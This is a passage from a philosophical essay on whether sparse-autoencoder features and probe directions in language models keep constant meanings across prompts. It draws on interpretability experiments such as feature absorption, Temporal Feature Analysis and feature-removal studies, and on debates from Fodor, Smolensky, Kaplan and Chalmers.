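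The oddest case is a feature labelled as being about climate change that was active on 96.67% of all tokens. On the invariance score of Goodfellow and colleagues, where a unit that is always on gets 1, this feature could get at most 1/0.9667, or about 1.03, even if it never missed a mention of the climate. (A higher threshold for what counts as firing might improve the score.)

Ronge and colleagues looked for problems by hand and don't claim that their examples are representative. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead tested 1,000 entries drawn at random from the dictionary of a standard SAE for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. An entry passed if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a concept, and no surface rule such as a fixed phrase could explain the match. Only 17.2% passed. Some of the failures may be entries that are rarely active, but features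 like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are clearly a minority in this dictionary.

Wang and colleagues also looked at backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another. Writers often signal this with "wait", and an SAE feature was active on that word, but it was also active on a sentence asking someone to wait by an entrance. When they removed the signal words from passages that contained backtracking, two kinds of ordinary SAE detected fewer than 5% of the passages. A new kind, which they trained on the average activation over 32 to 512 tokens, detected 66%. The model's activations therefore carried information about backtracking that did not depend on the signal words. The ordinary SAEs mostly missed this information, so a feature that tracks wording does not prove that the model tracks only wording.

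### Features that go silent

SAE training can also make a feature miss cases of its own subject. Suppose that a toy model's activation is (8, 0) for a passage about cows and (8, 6) for one about horses. The first number marks animals in general and the second marks horses in particular. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could rebuild the horse activation from eight units of "animal" and six of "horse". The usual training penalty adds up the amounts, so this costs 14. If the second direction is (0.8, 0.6) instead, ten units of it rebuild the same activation exactly:

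$$(8, 6) = 8\,(1, 0) + 6\,(0, 1) = 10\,(0.8, 0.6)$$

The penalty for this is only 10, so training favours it. The animal feature is then zero for horses, because the more specific feature also represents that they are animals. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 for features that track the first letter of a word. A feature for words beginning with S could fail to fire on one such word because another feature already covered it.

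The usual way of labelling features rarely reveals that a feature misses some of the cases its label covers. The passages that activate the animal feature in the toy example are about cows, sheep and pigs, so the labelling model writes "animals". Every passage it checks will fit that label, and the specificity will be perfect. Only a sensitivity test that happens to include horses will show that the feature doesn't fire on them.

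Absorption breaks trigger invariance in the feature but not necessarily in the activations. The cow passage and the horse passage both still have a value of 8 along the direction (1, 0), and a linear probe for animals would detect animals equally well in both. Anyone who argues for premise 1 can fairly reply that the model's state was constant and the SAE divided it up badly. But then they can't rely on SAE features as a direct view of the model's states when the features do look constant.

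### How much of the constancy comes from the SAE?

A high interpretability score is also easier to get than it seems. In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of SAEs, such as the dictionary directions, at random values and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

If a model gives similar activations to texts about similar things, then almost any direction with a high enough threshold will pick out some groups of similar texts, and a labelling model will find something they share. This regularity is real, and the model's weights produce it by placing similar texts close together. But it gives us no reason to think the model uses that particular direction as a unit.

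Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, raise a deeper problem with what SAE training assumes. Write $h_t$ for the activation at position $t$ and $f_t$ for the list of feature amounts that the SAE gives it. In slightly simplified form, training minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( |h_t - W_{\text{dec}} f_t|^2 + \lambda R(f_t) \Big)$$

where $R$ is the penalty for using features and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Every term concerns a single position, and the penalty is the same at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth. A statistician can read a penalty of this kind as a prior, that is, an expectation about the features before seeing any data:

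$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(f_t)\big)$$

The prior is a product of identical terms, so under it the features at one position are independent of those at the next, and every position should need about the same number of features.

The statistical properties of language change over the course of a text, and so do those of a model's activations. Lubana and colleagues measured activations in two models and found that the number of dimensions they occupy grows steadily through a text. In artificial data that they built to have the same statistical properties at every position, that number stayed nearly constant. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation.

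The constancy of features may plausibly come from the tool, though *Priors in Time* doesn't draw this conclusion. An SAE processes one activation at a time, so it is good at finding things that look the same wherever they occur. Information that builds up over a passage is harder to fit into a small number of independent features. It may end up scattered across many features or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so as much as 35% could be missing. A survey of features would then make the model's states look more constant than they are, because the changeable ones are less likely to become features.

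Looking only at an SAE's features can make a prompt seem to change words' representations less than it does. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Park and colleagues, in which the prompt listed "apple" and other familiar words in the order of a random walk on a grid, giving them new neighbours. When Lubana and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the grid was visible in the model's activations but only partly visible in the SAE's features.

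Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two:

$$h_t = h_t^{\text{predictable}} + h_t^{\text{novel}}$$

A small attention step builds the predictable part of each activation from earlier positions in the text. An ordinary SAE then handles the remaining, novel part, so only that part has to meet the assumption of independence. The method rebuilds activations about as accurately as standard SAEs do, and the novel part still yields features with readable labels.

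In short stories, SAE features grouped tokens mostly by word, such as one "and" with another elsewhere in the story, while the predictable part grouped them by event. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, comparisons between SAE features matched the misleading reading about an old man, while the predictable part linked the words as the correct reading requires. The predictable part also recovered the whole grid from the random walk.

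Some of this success comes from the method's assumptions. The predictable part is a weighted mixture of earlier positions, so neighbouring tokens will tend to have similar predictable parts whatever the model is doing. Mixing in recent words would also produce some of the grid by itself, as it could have in the original experiment. Lubana and colleagues found that the method worked best around the middle of a model. In a late layer of Llama, the novel part accounted for most of the representation, and they suggest that ordinary SAEs may make the right assumptions there.

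The assumption of independence also doesn't explain the strongest examples of constancy. An SAE's training objective contains no information that a Korean sentence and a Greek one are about the same bridge, or that either is related to a photograph. An SAE can favour patterns that recur in the same form, but only if the model already produces them.

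## Whether a constant feature makes the same contribution each time

A feature that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge in six languages has a very stable trigger, but premise 2 of the argument from constancy is about the feature's effects. According to that premise, a recurring state makes the same contribution to the model's processing each time. Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated a similar claim in the late 1980s, when neural networks were tiny and the main question was whether anything like them could explain human thought.

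### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argue against connectionism, the project of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. They start from the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", which they call systematicity. Their explanation is that the two sentences contain the same words in a different arrangement. This works only if the words also mean the same thing in both sentences, so they add the principle that a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution to each expression in which it occurs".

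The same principle explains why "is a brown cow" implies "is brown". If "brown" meant brown in front of a noun and dead after "is", the inference would fail. Idioms are the exception, because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts are systematic in the same way sentences are, so mental representations must also have parts that keep their meaning from one thought to another.

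Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, replied that a network's representations do have parts, but that these parts change with context. To find a network's representation of coffee, he borrowed Pylyshyn's suggestion of taking the units that are active for a cup with coffee and subtracting those that are active for an empty cup. If each unit stands for something like "hot liquid", "burnt odour" or "upright container", the remaining units represent a hot brown liquid with a burnt odour, touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee instead gives burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder, and starting from a tree gives brown beans hanging in mid-air. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, quotes Smolensky as saying that "nothing other than a type of family resemblance" holds these patterns together. Smolensky thought the resemblance was enough for a network to process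 them in similar ways, so that its thoughts would have parts in an approximate sense.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, answered Smolensky with a dilemma. If connectionism can't account for systematicity, it is not an adequate basis for a theory of cognition. If it can, but only by using processes that are sensitive to the parts of mental representations, it at best describes how a language of thought (a system of mental representations built like sentences) is implemented. Smolensky hoped to avoid both outcomes by spreading each representation over many units, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this doesn't work.

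They had a demanding idea of what a part is. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, the parts have to be explicit, so that the whole can't occur without them, just as nobody can write "John loves the girl" without writing "John". Hadley adds that they also wanted the parts to have causal effects of their own, and denied that the parts did in another of Smolensky's schemes, which multiplies the pattern for each part by a pattern for its role and adds the products. When Smolensky later announced a solution in which vectors encode tree-like structures, Fodor (1997) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that it still didn't work.

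Lormand considers why a part should need a constant meaning. If a symbol *a* meant one thing in *Fa* and another in *Ga*, we would have to know what the whole meant before we could tell what *a* meant. We then couldn't use the meaning of *a* to explain the meaning of the whole, which is what the meanings of parts were supposed to do.

Lormand denies that the coffee patterns change their meaning in this way. If one unit means hot liquid and another means burnt odour, then a pattern with both units active means a hot liquid with a burnt odour wherever it occurs, not coffee. A symbol for coffee in a cup should also respond to a cup of dried coffee, and the "cup with coffee" pattern wouldn't. To represent the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, the network would need a further symbol that covers all three. Nothing in Smolensky's example prevents that symbol from being the same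 in every context.

Language models seem to provide evidence for both views. A word's whole vector behaves much as Smolensky described, because more than half of its variation is specific to the context. The Golden Gate Bridge feature looks more like Lormand's further symbol, because it activates on both a photograph and a Korean sentence that have little else in common.

A sparse autoencoder also satisfies the requirement for explicit parts almost by definition, since each active feature adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the rebuilt activation. It is less clear whether the model itself divides the activation this way. The remaining requirement, from Fodor and Pylyshyn, is that the part make the same contribution to each whole.

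### Removing one feature in many prompts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how far a feature's effects agree from prompt to prompt. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion weights, and SAEs trained on its activations after layer 12. For a prompt $c$ in which feature $j$ is active, they let the SAE rebuild the activation twice, once with every feature in place ($\bar h^{(c)}$) and once with feature $j$ set to zero ($\hat h_j^{(c)}$). They put each version back into the model, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the score that each token in the vocabulary received before softmax. The effect of removing the feature is the difference:

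$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi_c\big(\hat h_j^{(c)}\big) - \phi_c\big(\bar h^{(c)}\big)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is everything the model computes after layer 12 on that prompt. Comparing two rebuilt activations, rather than a rebuilt one with the original, keeps the SAE's errors out of the result.

At layer 12 itself the change is simple. If $f_j^{(c)}$ is the amount of the feature and $d_j$ its direction in the SAE's dictionary, then

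$$\hat h_j^{(c)} - \bar h^{(c)} = -f_j^{(c)}\, d_j$$

so removing the feature always moves the activation along the same line, by more or less depending on how active the feature was. The later layers then combine that change with the rest of the prompt, and the resulting changes in the scores can point in quite different directions.

To measure the agreement, Hoang and colleagues scale each effect to length 1, which gives a list of directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for the $n$ prompts, and average the cosine over all pairs:

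$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{2}{n^2 - n}\sum_{i < k} v_i \cdot v_k = \frac{|S|^2 - n}{n^2 - n}, \qquad S = v_1 + \dots + v_n$$

This is the same calculation as Ethayarajh's self-similarity for words, but it compares changes in the output instead of activations. The second form is a shortcut that needs only the sum of the directions.

Suppose a vocabulary contains only "cup" and "bean", and removing a coffee feature in three prompts changes the scores of these two words by (−3, −4), (−4, −3) and (−5, 0). All three effects have length 5, and the cosines between them are 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8, so $C_{\text{ray}}$ is about 0.79. The shortcut gives the same value, since $S$ is (−2.4, −1.4), its squared length is 7.72, and (7.72 − 3)/6 is about 0.79. Hoang and colleagues require at least 0.80 before they say a feature's effects form a single direction, so this feature falls just below their threshold,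 even though removing it lowered the score of "cup" every time.

A feature that fails this test can still have effects that follow a pattern. Hoang and colleagues check in turn whether the effects lie along one line but point both ways, fall into a few separate directions, or stay within a space of up to eight dimensions. They label a feature "diffuse" if its effects fit none of these patterns and spread over many dimensions, and "undefined" if no other label fits. They don't label features with fewer than eight usable prompts.

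### Features for information and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features from pointer-like ones. The terms come from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer is the address where data is stored. A value-like feature is tied to a piece of information. Their example is a feature for Paris, which might matter both in a prompt about the capital of France and in one comparing tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever material the prompt contains.

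They looked for pointer-like features with four tasks:

- **Copying.** The prompt is a string of random words in which a sequence such as "attorney impair georgia all berry" occurs twice. The model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Labelling.** The prompt assigns a label to each set of words, so that "produce" and "smell", for instance, go with "find". The model has to spot the set among distractors and give its label.
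- **Made-up categories.** The prompt says that every storpist is a stopin, and the model has to apply this to a new name.
- **Translation.** The prompt gives a few word pairs in two languages and asks for another. This is a mixed case, since the model also needs vocabulary that it learned in training.

For each task, the researchers collected 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. They kept the features that were active on at least 90% of those prompts and across nearly all the variants of the task. Doing this with three types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero, gave 239 selections. Some features are counted more than once because they were selected for more than one task. In one SAE, for example, four of the five copying features were also among the nine labelling features.

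These features matter to the tasks. Removing those nine labelling features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average. In all twelve combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing others, although the difference was sometimes small. For copying with the standard (ReLU) SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing others.

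To find the value-like features, Hoang and colleagues used a test called RAVEL. Given "The city of Paris is located in the country of", the model should answer "France". The experimenter then replaces part of the activation with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. If that part encodes only the city's country, the answer should become "Japan", while the model's answers about other facts, such as the city's language, should stay the same. An automatic search selected the smallest set of features in each SAE that could do this. After leaving out features with too little data, they had 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750 value-like features in the three SAEs.

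| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Other low-dimensional structure | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Opposite or several separate directions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

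Single directions, which would indicate one steady effect, are rare in every column, at about 1.3% for the pointer-like selections and between 0.06% and 1.2% for the value-like features. Value-like features show some low-dimensional structure much more often, in 14%, 36% and 30% of cases depending on the SAE, against about 1% of the pointer-like selections. But being tied to a fixed piece of information evidently doesn't give a feature a fixed effect on the next word.

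The undefined cases are hard to interpret. They make up two-thirds of the pointer-like selections, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to them. These features failed the test for a single direction, but a feature can fail narrowly, with a score of 0.79, or completely, with a score of 0. The experiment also covers only one fairly small model, one layer, SAEs of one size and at most 64 artificial prompts per feature. The effects on the final scores also include everything the later layers did. Hoang and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement layer by layer to find where a compact change inside the model becomes diffuse.

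The value-like features are also a poor substitute for a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge one. In the ReLU SAE, the search selected 12,900 features before the exclusions, about a fifth of the dictionary. It selected them as a group, so any one of them may do little by itself or have no clear subject. A more direct test of premise 2 would be to take a few hundred features that respond to one subject across several languages and measure how well their effects agree.

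### One meaning with many effects

A more basic problem with using such a test against premise 2 is that a part can contribute the same thing to every whole and still affect each whole differently. For example, "3" stands for the same number in 3 + 4, 3 × 4 and 10 − 3, but replacing it with 2 lowers the first result by 1, lowers the second by 4 and raises the third by 1.

The same can happen with words. One example uses the prompts "Paris is the capital of", "People in Paris speak" and "Paris is on the continent of". Suppose that a model has a feature for Paris, and that removing it lowers the right answer's score by 5 each time and does nothing else. The scores for "France", "French" and "Europe" then change by (−5, 0, 0), (0, −5, 0) and (0, 0, −5). The cosine between any two of these changes is 0, so $C_{\text{ray}}$ is 0. Yet "Paris" has the same meaning in all three prompts, and the feature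 raises the score of the right answer each time, as a representation of Paris should.

Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that a word makes roughly the same contribution to each phrase it appears in, but they didn't require the result to be the same each time. A good book is good to read, a good rest leaves you refreshed, and a good fight is fun to watch. They suggest that "good" means roughly the same in all three, namely that the thing satisfies our interest in things of its kind. That is why you can know that a good flurg satisfies the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is.

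A feature's effect can also reverse while its contribution stays the same. The number 3 contributes the same value to 10 + 3 and 10 − 3, but it raises the first result and lowers the second. The vector made "yes" more likely in one prompt and "no" more likely after the chakras conversation, so effect invariance failed. But we can't tell from the reversal alone whether the vector's contribution changed or the conversation changed what the model did with it.

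A diffuse result was almost inevitable for the copying task. The answers are random words, so a feature that helps the model copy has to favour "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next. If removing the feature had pushed the scores in the same direction every time, that would have been a reason to doubt that it was involved in copying.

Hoang and colleagues make much the same point about copying "apple" and copying "car". They also expect that suppressing a feature for France could favour "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another. These results are a problem for steering, their main interest, because steering needs a feature to have a fixed effect. The results are much weaker evidence that the features lack a constant meaning.

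But this defence of premise 2 could also apply to a direction picked at random. The later layers use the same weights in every prompt, so they compute the output from a feature or a random direction, together with its surroundings, by the same procedure each time. If that were enough for "the same contribution", every direction would satisfy premise 2, and the premise would not support the claim that some of them have meanings. A defender of the argument needs a version of the premise that holds for the Paris feature but not for a random direction.

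### A fairer test

One improvement would be to swap a state instead of removing it. Readers fill in a missing word differently depending on the sentence, and presumably something similar happens in a model. The effect of removing a feature therefore combines the loss of its contribution with the effect of whatever took its place. Replacing the state for Paris with the state for Madrid leaves no gap, and the experimenter can predict what should happen in each prompt if these states stand for cities.

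| Prompt | Answer before the swap | Predicted answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of" | France | Spain |
| "People in Paris mostly speak" | French | Spanish |
| "Paris is on the continent of" | Europe | Europe |
| "The number of letters in the word 'Paris' is" | five | five |

The last two rows matter because the state should sometimes make no difference. If the last answer changed to "six", the swap would have changed what the model represents about the word, not just which city it is about.

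Write $a_c(x)$ for the right answer to prompt $c$ if the city were $x$, and $m_c(x)$ for the answer the model gives once the state for $x$ is in place. A simple score over $n$ prompts is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } m_c(x) = a_c(x)}{n}$$

Two of the four answers in the table stay the same, and the other two do not change in a common direction. A model that gave all four predicted answers would still have a fit of 1. Swapping a random direction should give a poor fit, because it would either leave "France" and "French" in place or change the answers in ways unrelated to Madrid.

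RAVEL already contains most of this test, but Hoang and colleagues used it to pick out a large group of features. A test of premise 2 would have to grade a single feature, or a small group with one subject, on prompts that weren't used to choose the features. It should also swap other features that are about equally active, as a comparison like the one in their removal experiments. Otherwise a good score might only show that the model's answers to those prompts were easy to change.

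For a copying feature, the prediction would be about whichever word is correct in that prompt. Suppose that removing the feature lowers the score of "apple" by 5 in one prompt, "car" by 5 in the next and "enlarged" by 5 in a third. $C_{\text{ray}}$ is again 0, but the score of the word to be copied falls by the same amount every time, so something is constant here, although it looks more like a rule than a meaning. Hoang and colleagues' removal experiments hint that real features might do well on such a measure. They can't settle the question, because the researchers removed the features as a group and counted wrong answers, which gives little evidence of how each feature affected the correct word's score.

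The measurement should also focus on changes that affect the output. In $C_{\text{ray}}$ every token in the vocabulary counts equally, including the great majority that have no real chance of coming next. If removing a feature raised all the scores by the same amount, softmax would leave the probabilities unchanged, but the cosines would register a large effect that pointed the same way each time. (In Gemma 2 the probabilities would shift slightly, because the model compresses large scores before softmax.) Comparing next-token probabilities would avoid both problems.

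A fairer test creates a problem for the argument from constancy, however. The prediction that "France" should become "Spain" depends on the hypothesis that the states stand for cities. If we supposed instead that they stand for the words "Paris" and "Madrid", the predictions would be partly different, and so would the verdict on whether the contribution was the same. But the argument was supposed to go from a constant contribution in premise 2 to a content in premise 3. If we need a proposed content to recognize the contribution as constant, its constancy can help to confirm the proposal, but we can't observe the constancy first and infer the content from it. The stricter test avoids this problem because it compares raw changes in the scores, which requires no proposed content, but only 28 of the nearly 10,900 selections that Hoang and colleagues examined pass it.

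## A constant meaning or a constant rule for producing meanings

A feature that helps a model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next may be doing the same thing both times, even though it favours a different word. English has words that work like this. If Maria and Tom both say "I am hungry", they use "I" in the same way but talk about different people. Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, accounts for this by giving such words two kinds of meaning. The content of a sentence on an occasion is what the speaker says with it, such as that Maria is hungry. The character is the rule that determines the content in each context. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer. Kaplan represents both as functions:

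$$\text{character}: \text{contexts} \to \text{contents}, \qquad \text{content}: \text{circumstances} \to \text{extensions}$$

Circumstances are ways the world could be. In given circumstances, the extension of a sentence is its truth or falsity, and the extension of a name is the object it refers to.

The same words can therefore have different contents on different days, as "I was insulted yesterday" expresses one claim today and another tomorrow. Someone who says "Today is beautiful" on Tuesday has to use different words, "Yesterday was beautiful," to express the same content on Wednesday. Kaplan holds that expressions without words like "I" and "today" have a fixed character, which gives the same content in every context. For example, "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077" expresses the same claim no matter who says it or when.

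This is a problem for premise 3 of the argument from constancy, which holds that a constant state has the same content each time. The word "I" keeps its form and its rule, but its content changes with the speaker. So the fact that a vector stays the same across prompts is not, by itself, evidence that its content does. The distinction also helps the argument's defenders. If a representation varies with the prompt according to a fixed rule, that variation is not evidence against the weights fixing meaning. Defenders could weaken premise 3 to say that a constant state has the same character, or rule, each time. The weights would then fix characters, and the contents would still depend on the context.

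### Two copies of one network

The context may include more than the prompt. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and behaves like water. *The Components of Content* (Chalmers, 2002) retells the story with Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his internally identical twin on Twin Earth. Neither knows any chemistry. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, he is thinking about H2O, while Twin Oscar is thinking about XYZ. If that is right, what goes on inside a thinker doesn't determine what their thoughts are about.

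Philosophers call content wide (or broad) if it depends on the thinker's surroundings, and narrow if every internal duplicate of the thinker shares it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, the more popular view is externalism, the idea that contents depend partly on the world outside the thinker.

Human bodies contain water, so Oscar and his twin can't be exact duplicates, a small flaw in the story that Chalmers sets aside. Networks avoid this problem. Suppose people on Twin Earth happen to have written exactly the same texts as people here, and engineers on both planets train the same network design on them from the same random starting numbers. The two sets of weights will be identical, and both networks will compute the same activations for the prompt "The lake is full of water". So if the state at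 "water" is about H2O here and XYZ there, the weights don't fix its content, even together with the prompt.

Anyone who thinks the state has a content must either limit the claim to narrow content or admit that the surroundings help to fix that content. Someone could instead reply that the state isn't about either substance.

It also matters which surroundings count. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would presumably still think about H2O at first and mistake XYZ for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, the philosopher White dealt with this in 1982 by separating the context in which a thinker acquires a thought from the context in which the thought occurs. For a network, the first would include the origins of its training text, and the second the prompt and where people are using the model.

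### Rows and diagonals

Chalmers's two-dimensional account describes both what the twins share and how they differ. It starts from two ways of thinking about a world with XYZ in its lakes. The first is to suppose that our own lakes turn out to contain XYZ, and always have. In that case water is XYZ, and the chemistry books are wrong. The second is to suppose that our lakes actually contain H2O but could have contained XYZ instead. On the view that Putnam and Saul Kripke made standard, they would then have contained something that merely resembled water.

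The table shows what "water" picks out on each supposition, with the description "the liquid in the lakes" for comparison.

| Lakes around the thinker | "Water" in a world with H2O lakes | "Water" in a world with XYZ lakes | "The liquid in the lakes" in a world with H2O lakes | "The liquid in the lakes" in a world with XYZ lakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | H2O | H2O | XYZ |
| XYZ | XYZ | XYZ | H2O | XYZ |

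Oscar's surroundings select the top row and Twin Oscar's the bottom one. For "water" the rows differ, so its content is wide. But the twins share the whole table. They also share its diagonal, which gives H2O if the thinker lives among H2O lakes and XYZ if the thinker lives among XYZ lakes. Write $T(v, w)$ for what the word picks out in world $w$ when the thinker's own surroundings are $v$, and $a$ for the thinker's actual surroundings. Then

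$$\text{row}: w \mapsto T(a, w), \qquad \text{diagonal}: v \mapsto T(v, v)$$

Chalmers calls the row the subjunctive intension and the diagonal the epistemic intension, and argues that the diagonal is narrow content. The diagonal explains why the twins act alike. If both want more water for a pot, both go to the sink, although they want different substances. "Water" and "the liquid in the lakes" have the same diagonal, even though their tables differ.

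The diagonal resembles one of Kaplan's characters, but the two are defined differently. Kaplan asks what a word would contribute if someone used it in another context. Chalmers asks what a thinker should conclude if they suppose that some context is their own, which makes sense even if nobody in that context uses the word. For example, the thought "someone is thinking" is true in every context in which anyone has it, but it is false if we suppose a world without thoughts.

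For a network, the context would consist of the prompt and the deployment setting, meaning the world in which the model is running. Only the prompt affects the activations. Suppose that one person in Leeds and another in Lima both type "Is it raining here?", and that nothing else in the prompt indicates where they are. The activations will be the same, but the questions are about different cities. With $F(\theta; x)$ for the activation that the weights $\theta$ produce from the prompt $x$, and $s$ for the setting, the content would be

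$$\text{content} = C\big(F(\theta; x),\, s\big)$$

where $C$ is the step from an activation in a setting to whatever it stands for. The character is this whole function of $x$ and $s$, with the weights held fixed. One prompt in one setting selects a single content from it, as Oscar's surroundings select one row of the table.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction between weights and activations. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. A network's weights would encode inactive beliefs like this one, and its activations would encode the judgments it is currently making. Chalmers also suggests that researchers can often avoid the problem of content depending on the network's environment by describing a state's content as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This description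 applies equally well on Earth and Twin Earth.

### Rereading the flip and the copying feature

If the factuality direction in Gemma 3 is supposed to mean "true", it stopped meaning that during the conversations about consciousness and chakras, which flipped its readings for questions on those topics. But if the role-play explanation that Lampinen and colleagues favour is right, the direction may have followed the same rule throughout, giving a high score to whatever a speaker in the model's current role would affirm.

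This rule also explains results other than the flip. The readings for general facts hardly changed, which fits the rule, since a speaker who claims to be a god may still affirm that sound can't cross a vacuum. In the scripted argument about consciousness, the readings changed at every turn, as did the answer the current speaker would affirm. The science-fiction stories had little effect, which also fits, since the author of a story doesn't affirm what happens in it.

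The researchers fitted the direction to mark answers given in the opposite day game as false. To cover this case, the rule would have to be that the direction follows what the speaker would sincerely say, rather than anything the speaker would say.

The rule seems to predict a high score for claims about the aether when a model plays Darwin, but Sturgeon, Africa and Black found only small shifts of this kind. They used a different direction and read it at a different point, so their result doesn't refute the rule. A better test would apply the direction from the chakras experiment to short historical roles.

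Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labelled answers. Its directions usually did worse than chance on questions about a conversation's topic, as the role-play rule would predict. But after a long conversation they were also unreliable on general facts, which a change of role doesn't explain. Some of the instability probably comes from using the method on prompts unlike those researchers developed it for.

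The copying feature, one of those that Hoang and colleagues call pointer-like, fits Kaplan's distinction even better. It might always mean "the item found earlier", whether that item is "apple" or "car". Its direction is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish apples from cars. The rest of the prompt has to determine which item the feature refers to, much as the speaker's identity determines who "I" refers to.

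However, this rule can't be right for some of the pointer-like features. One SAE had 14 features for the labelling task and 16 for translation, with an overlap of 0.36, or eight shared features. In the labelling task, the correct label has appeared earlier in the prompt, but in translation the model has to produce "Apfel" for "apple" after seeing only pairs like "chair" and "Stuhl", so there is no earlier "Apfel" to find.

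Those eight features could follow a broader rule, such as "the answer that the examples call for", or they could have a constant meaning, such as "the examples apply here", while other parts of the network find the answer. Removing the features would lower accuracy in either case, so we can't tell from the removal experiments whether they follow a constant rule, as the word "I" does, or have a constant meaning.

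### Why a rule is easy to find

A more serious objection is that some rule always exists, because any deterministic program turns inputs into internal states and so computes some function. For example, a program could give each letter its place in the alphabet and add up the numbers, so that "cab" gives 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. Calling this function the character of the total, and saying that its content in the context "cab" is 6, or a taxi, would only rename the fact that the program adds up letters. The weights supply $F$ in the formula above, but nothing so far supplies $C$.

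A mapping from states to contents isn't enough either, because "mappings are cheap", as Egan writes in *How to Think about Mental Content*. *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2021) discusses an extreme case, a function that assigns the content "2 + 2 = 4" to every thought anyone has. Internal duplicates always get the same content from this function, so it counts as an assignment of narrow content under the purely formal definition given by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. They therefore add conditions, such as that the assigned content must be true whenever the thought is. Bourget and Mendelovici think the condition that matters is that a thought must actually represent the content assigned to it. That seems right for people, but it can't serve as a test for networks, where the dispute is over whether the states represent anything.

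The word "I" doesn't have this problem, because linguistic conventions set its character. English speakers would correct someone who used "I" to refer to the listener. Chalmers mentions the view that language models inherit the meanings of the words they use, which might give "I" its usual character in a chatbot's reply. But English has no conventions about a direction in a model's middle layers, so the direction's character would have to come from something else.

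The objection also applies to the reading of the flip. Suppose researchers test a direction in 20 conversations, and in each one it either tracks truth or reverses it. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. Somebody could write a list to fit any of them, such as "truth in the first six conversations, the reverse in the seventh", and so on for all 20. That list would be a function from contexts to contents, but it wouldn't explain the pattern.

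A rule is more informative if it is short enough to state and mentions only things like speakers, patterns and topics, so that a person can apply it to a prompt without running the network. "Whatever the weights compute" is short, but a person couldn't apply it that way. If researchers had written down a dozen such rules before the experiment, and all the patterns were equally likely, the chance that any of the rules would fit all 20 conversations would be at most 12 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 87,000, so a fit would be hard to dismiss as luck.

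The rule should also predict what happens in new contexts. Lampinen and colleagues proposed role-play to explain results they already had. It predicts that in a debate about whether the Earth is flat, readings for questions about the Earth's shape will change with the speaker, while readings for questions about chemistry will stay the same. If the chemistry readings changed too, the rule would need exceptions, and with enough exceptions it would become a list of what happens in each context.

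Finally, the model's later layers should use the direction in a way that fits the rule. If the direction marks what the current speaker holds true, then pushing an activation along it should make the model continue as though the speaker held that view. Theories of mental content support this constraint. According to Chalmers, most of them appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses the state, or to both. A short rule that predicts new cases would show that a state carries information about the speaker's views, but not that the model uses that information.

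The factuality direction hasn't passed this last test, because the steering experiment used a different vector. The evidence is stronger for the copying features, since removing them makes the model copy less accurately, but the rule they follow is less clear.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders can accept that every program computes some function and still say that it matters which one. Every thrown ball follows some path, but people had to discover that the path is close to a parabola. If a rule about speakers or earlier words passed all three tests, that would also be a discovery about the network. It would support premise 5 as well, since the rule would hold across prompts that share little except the weights that process them.

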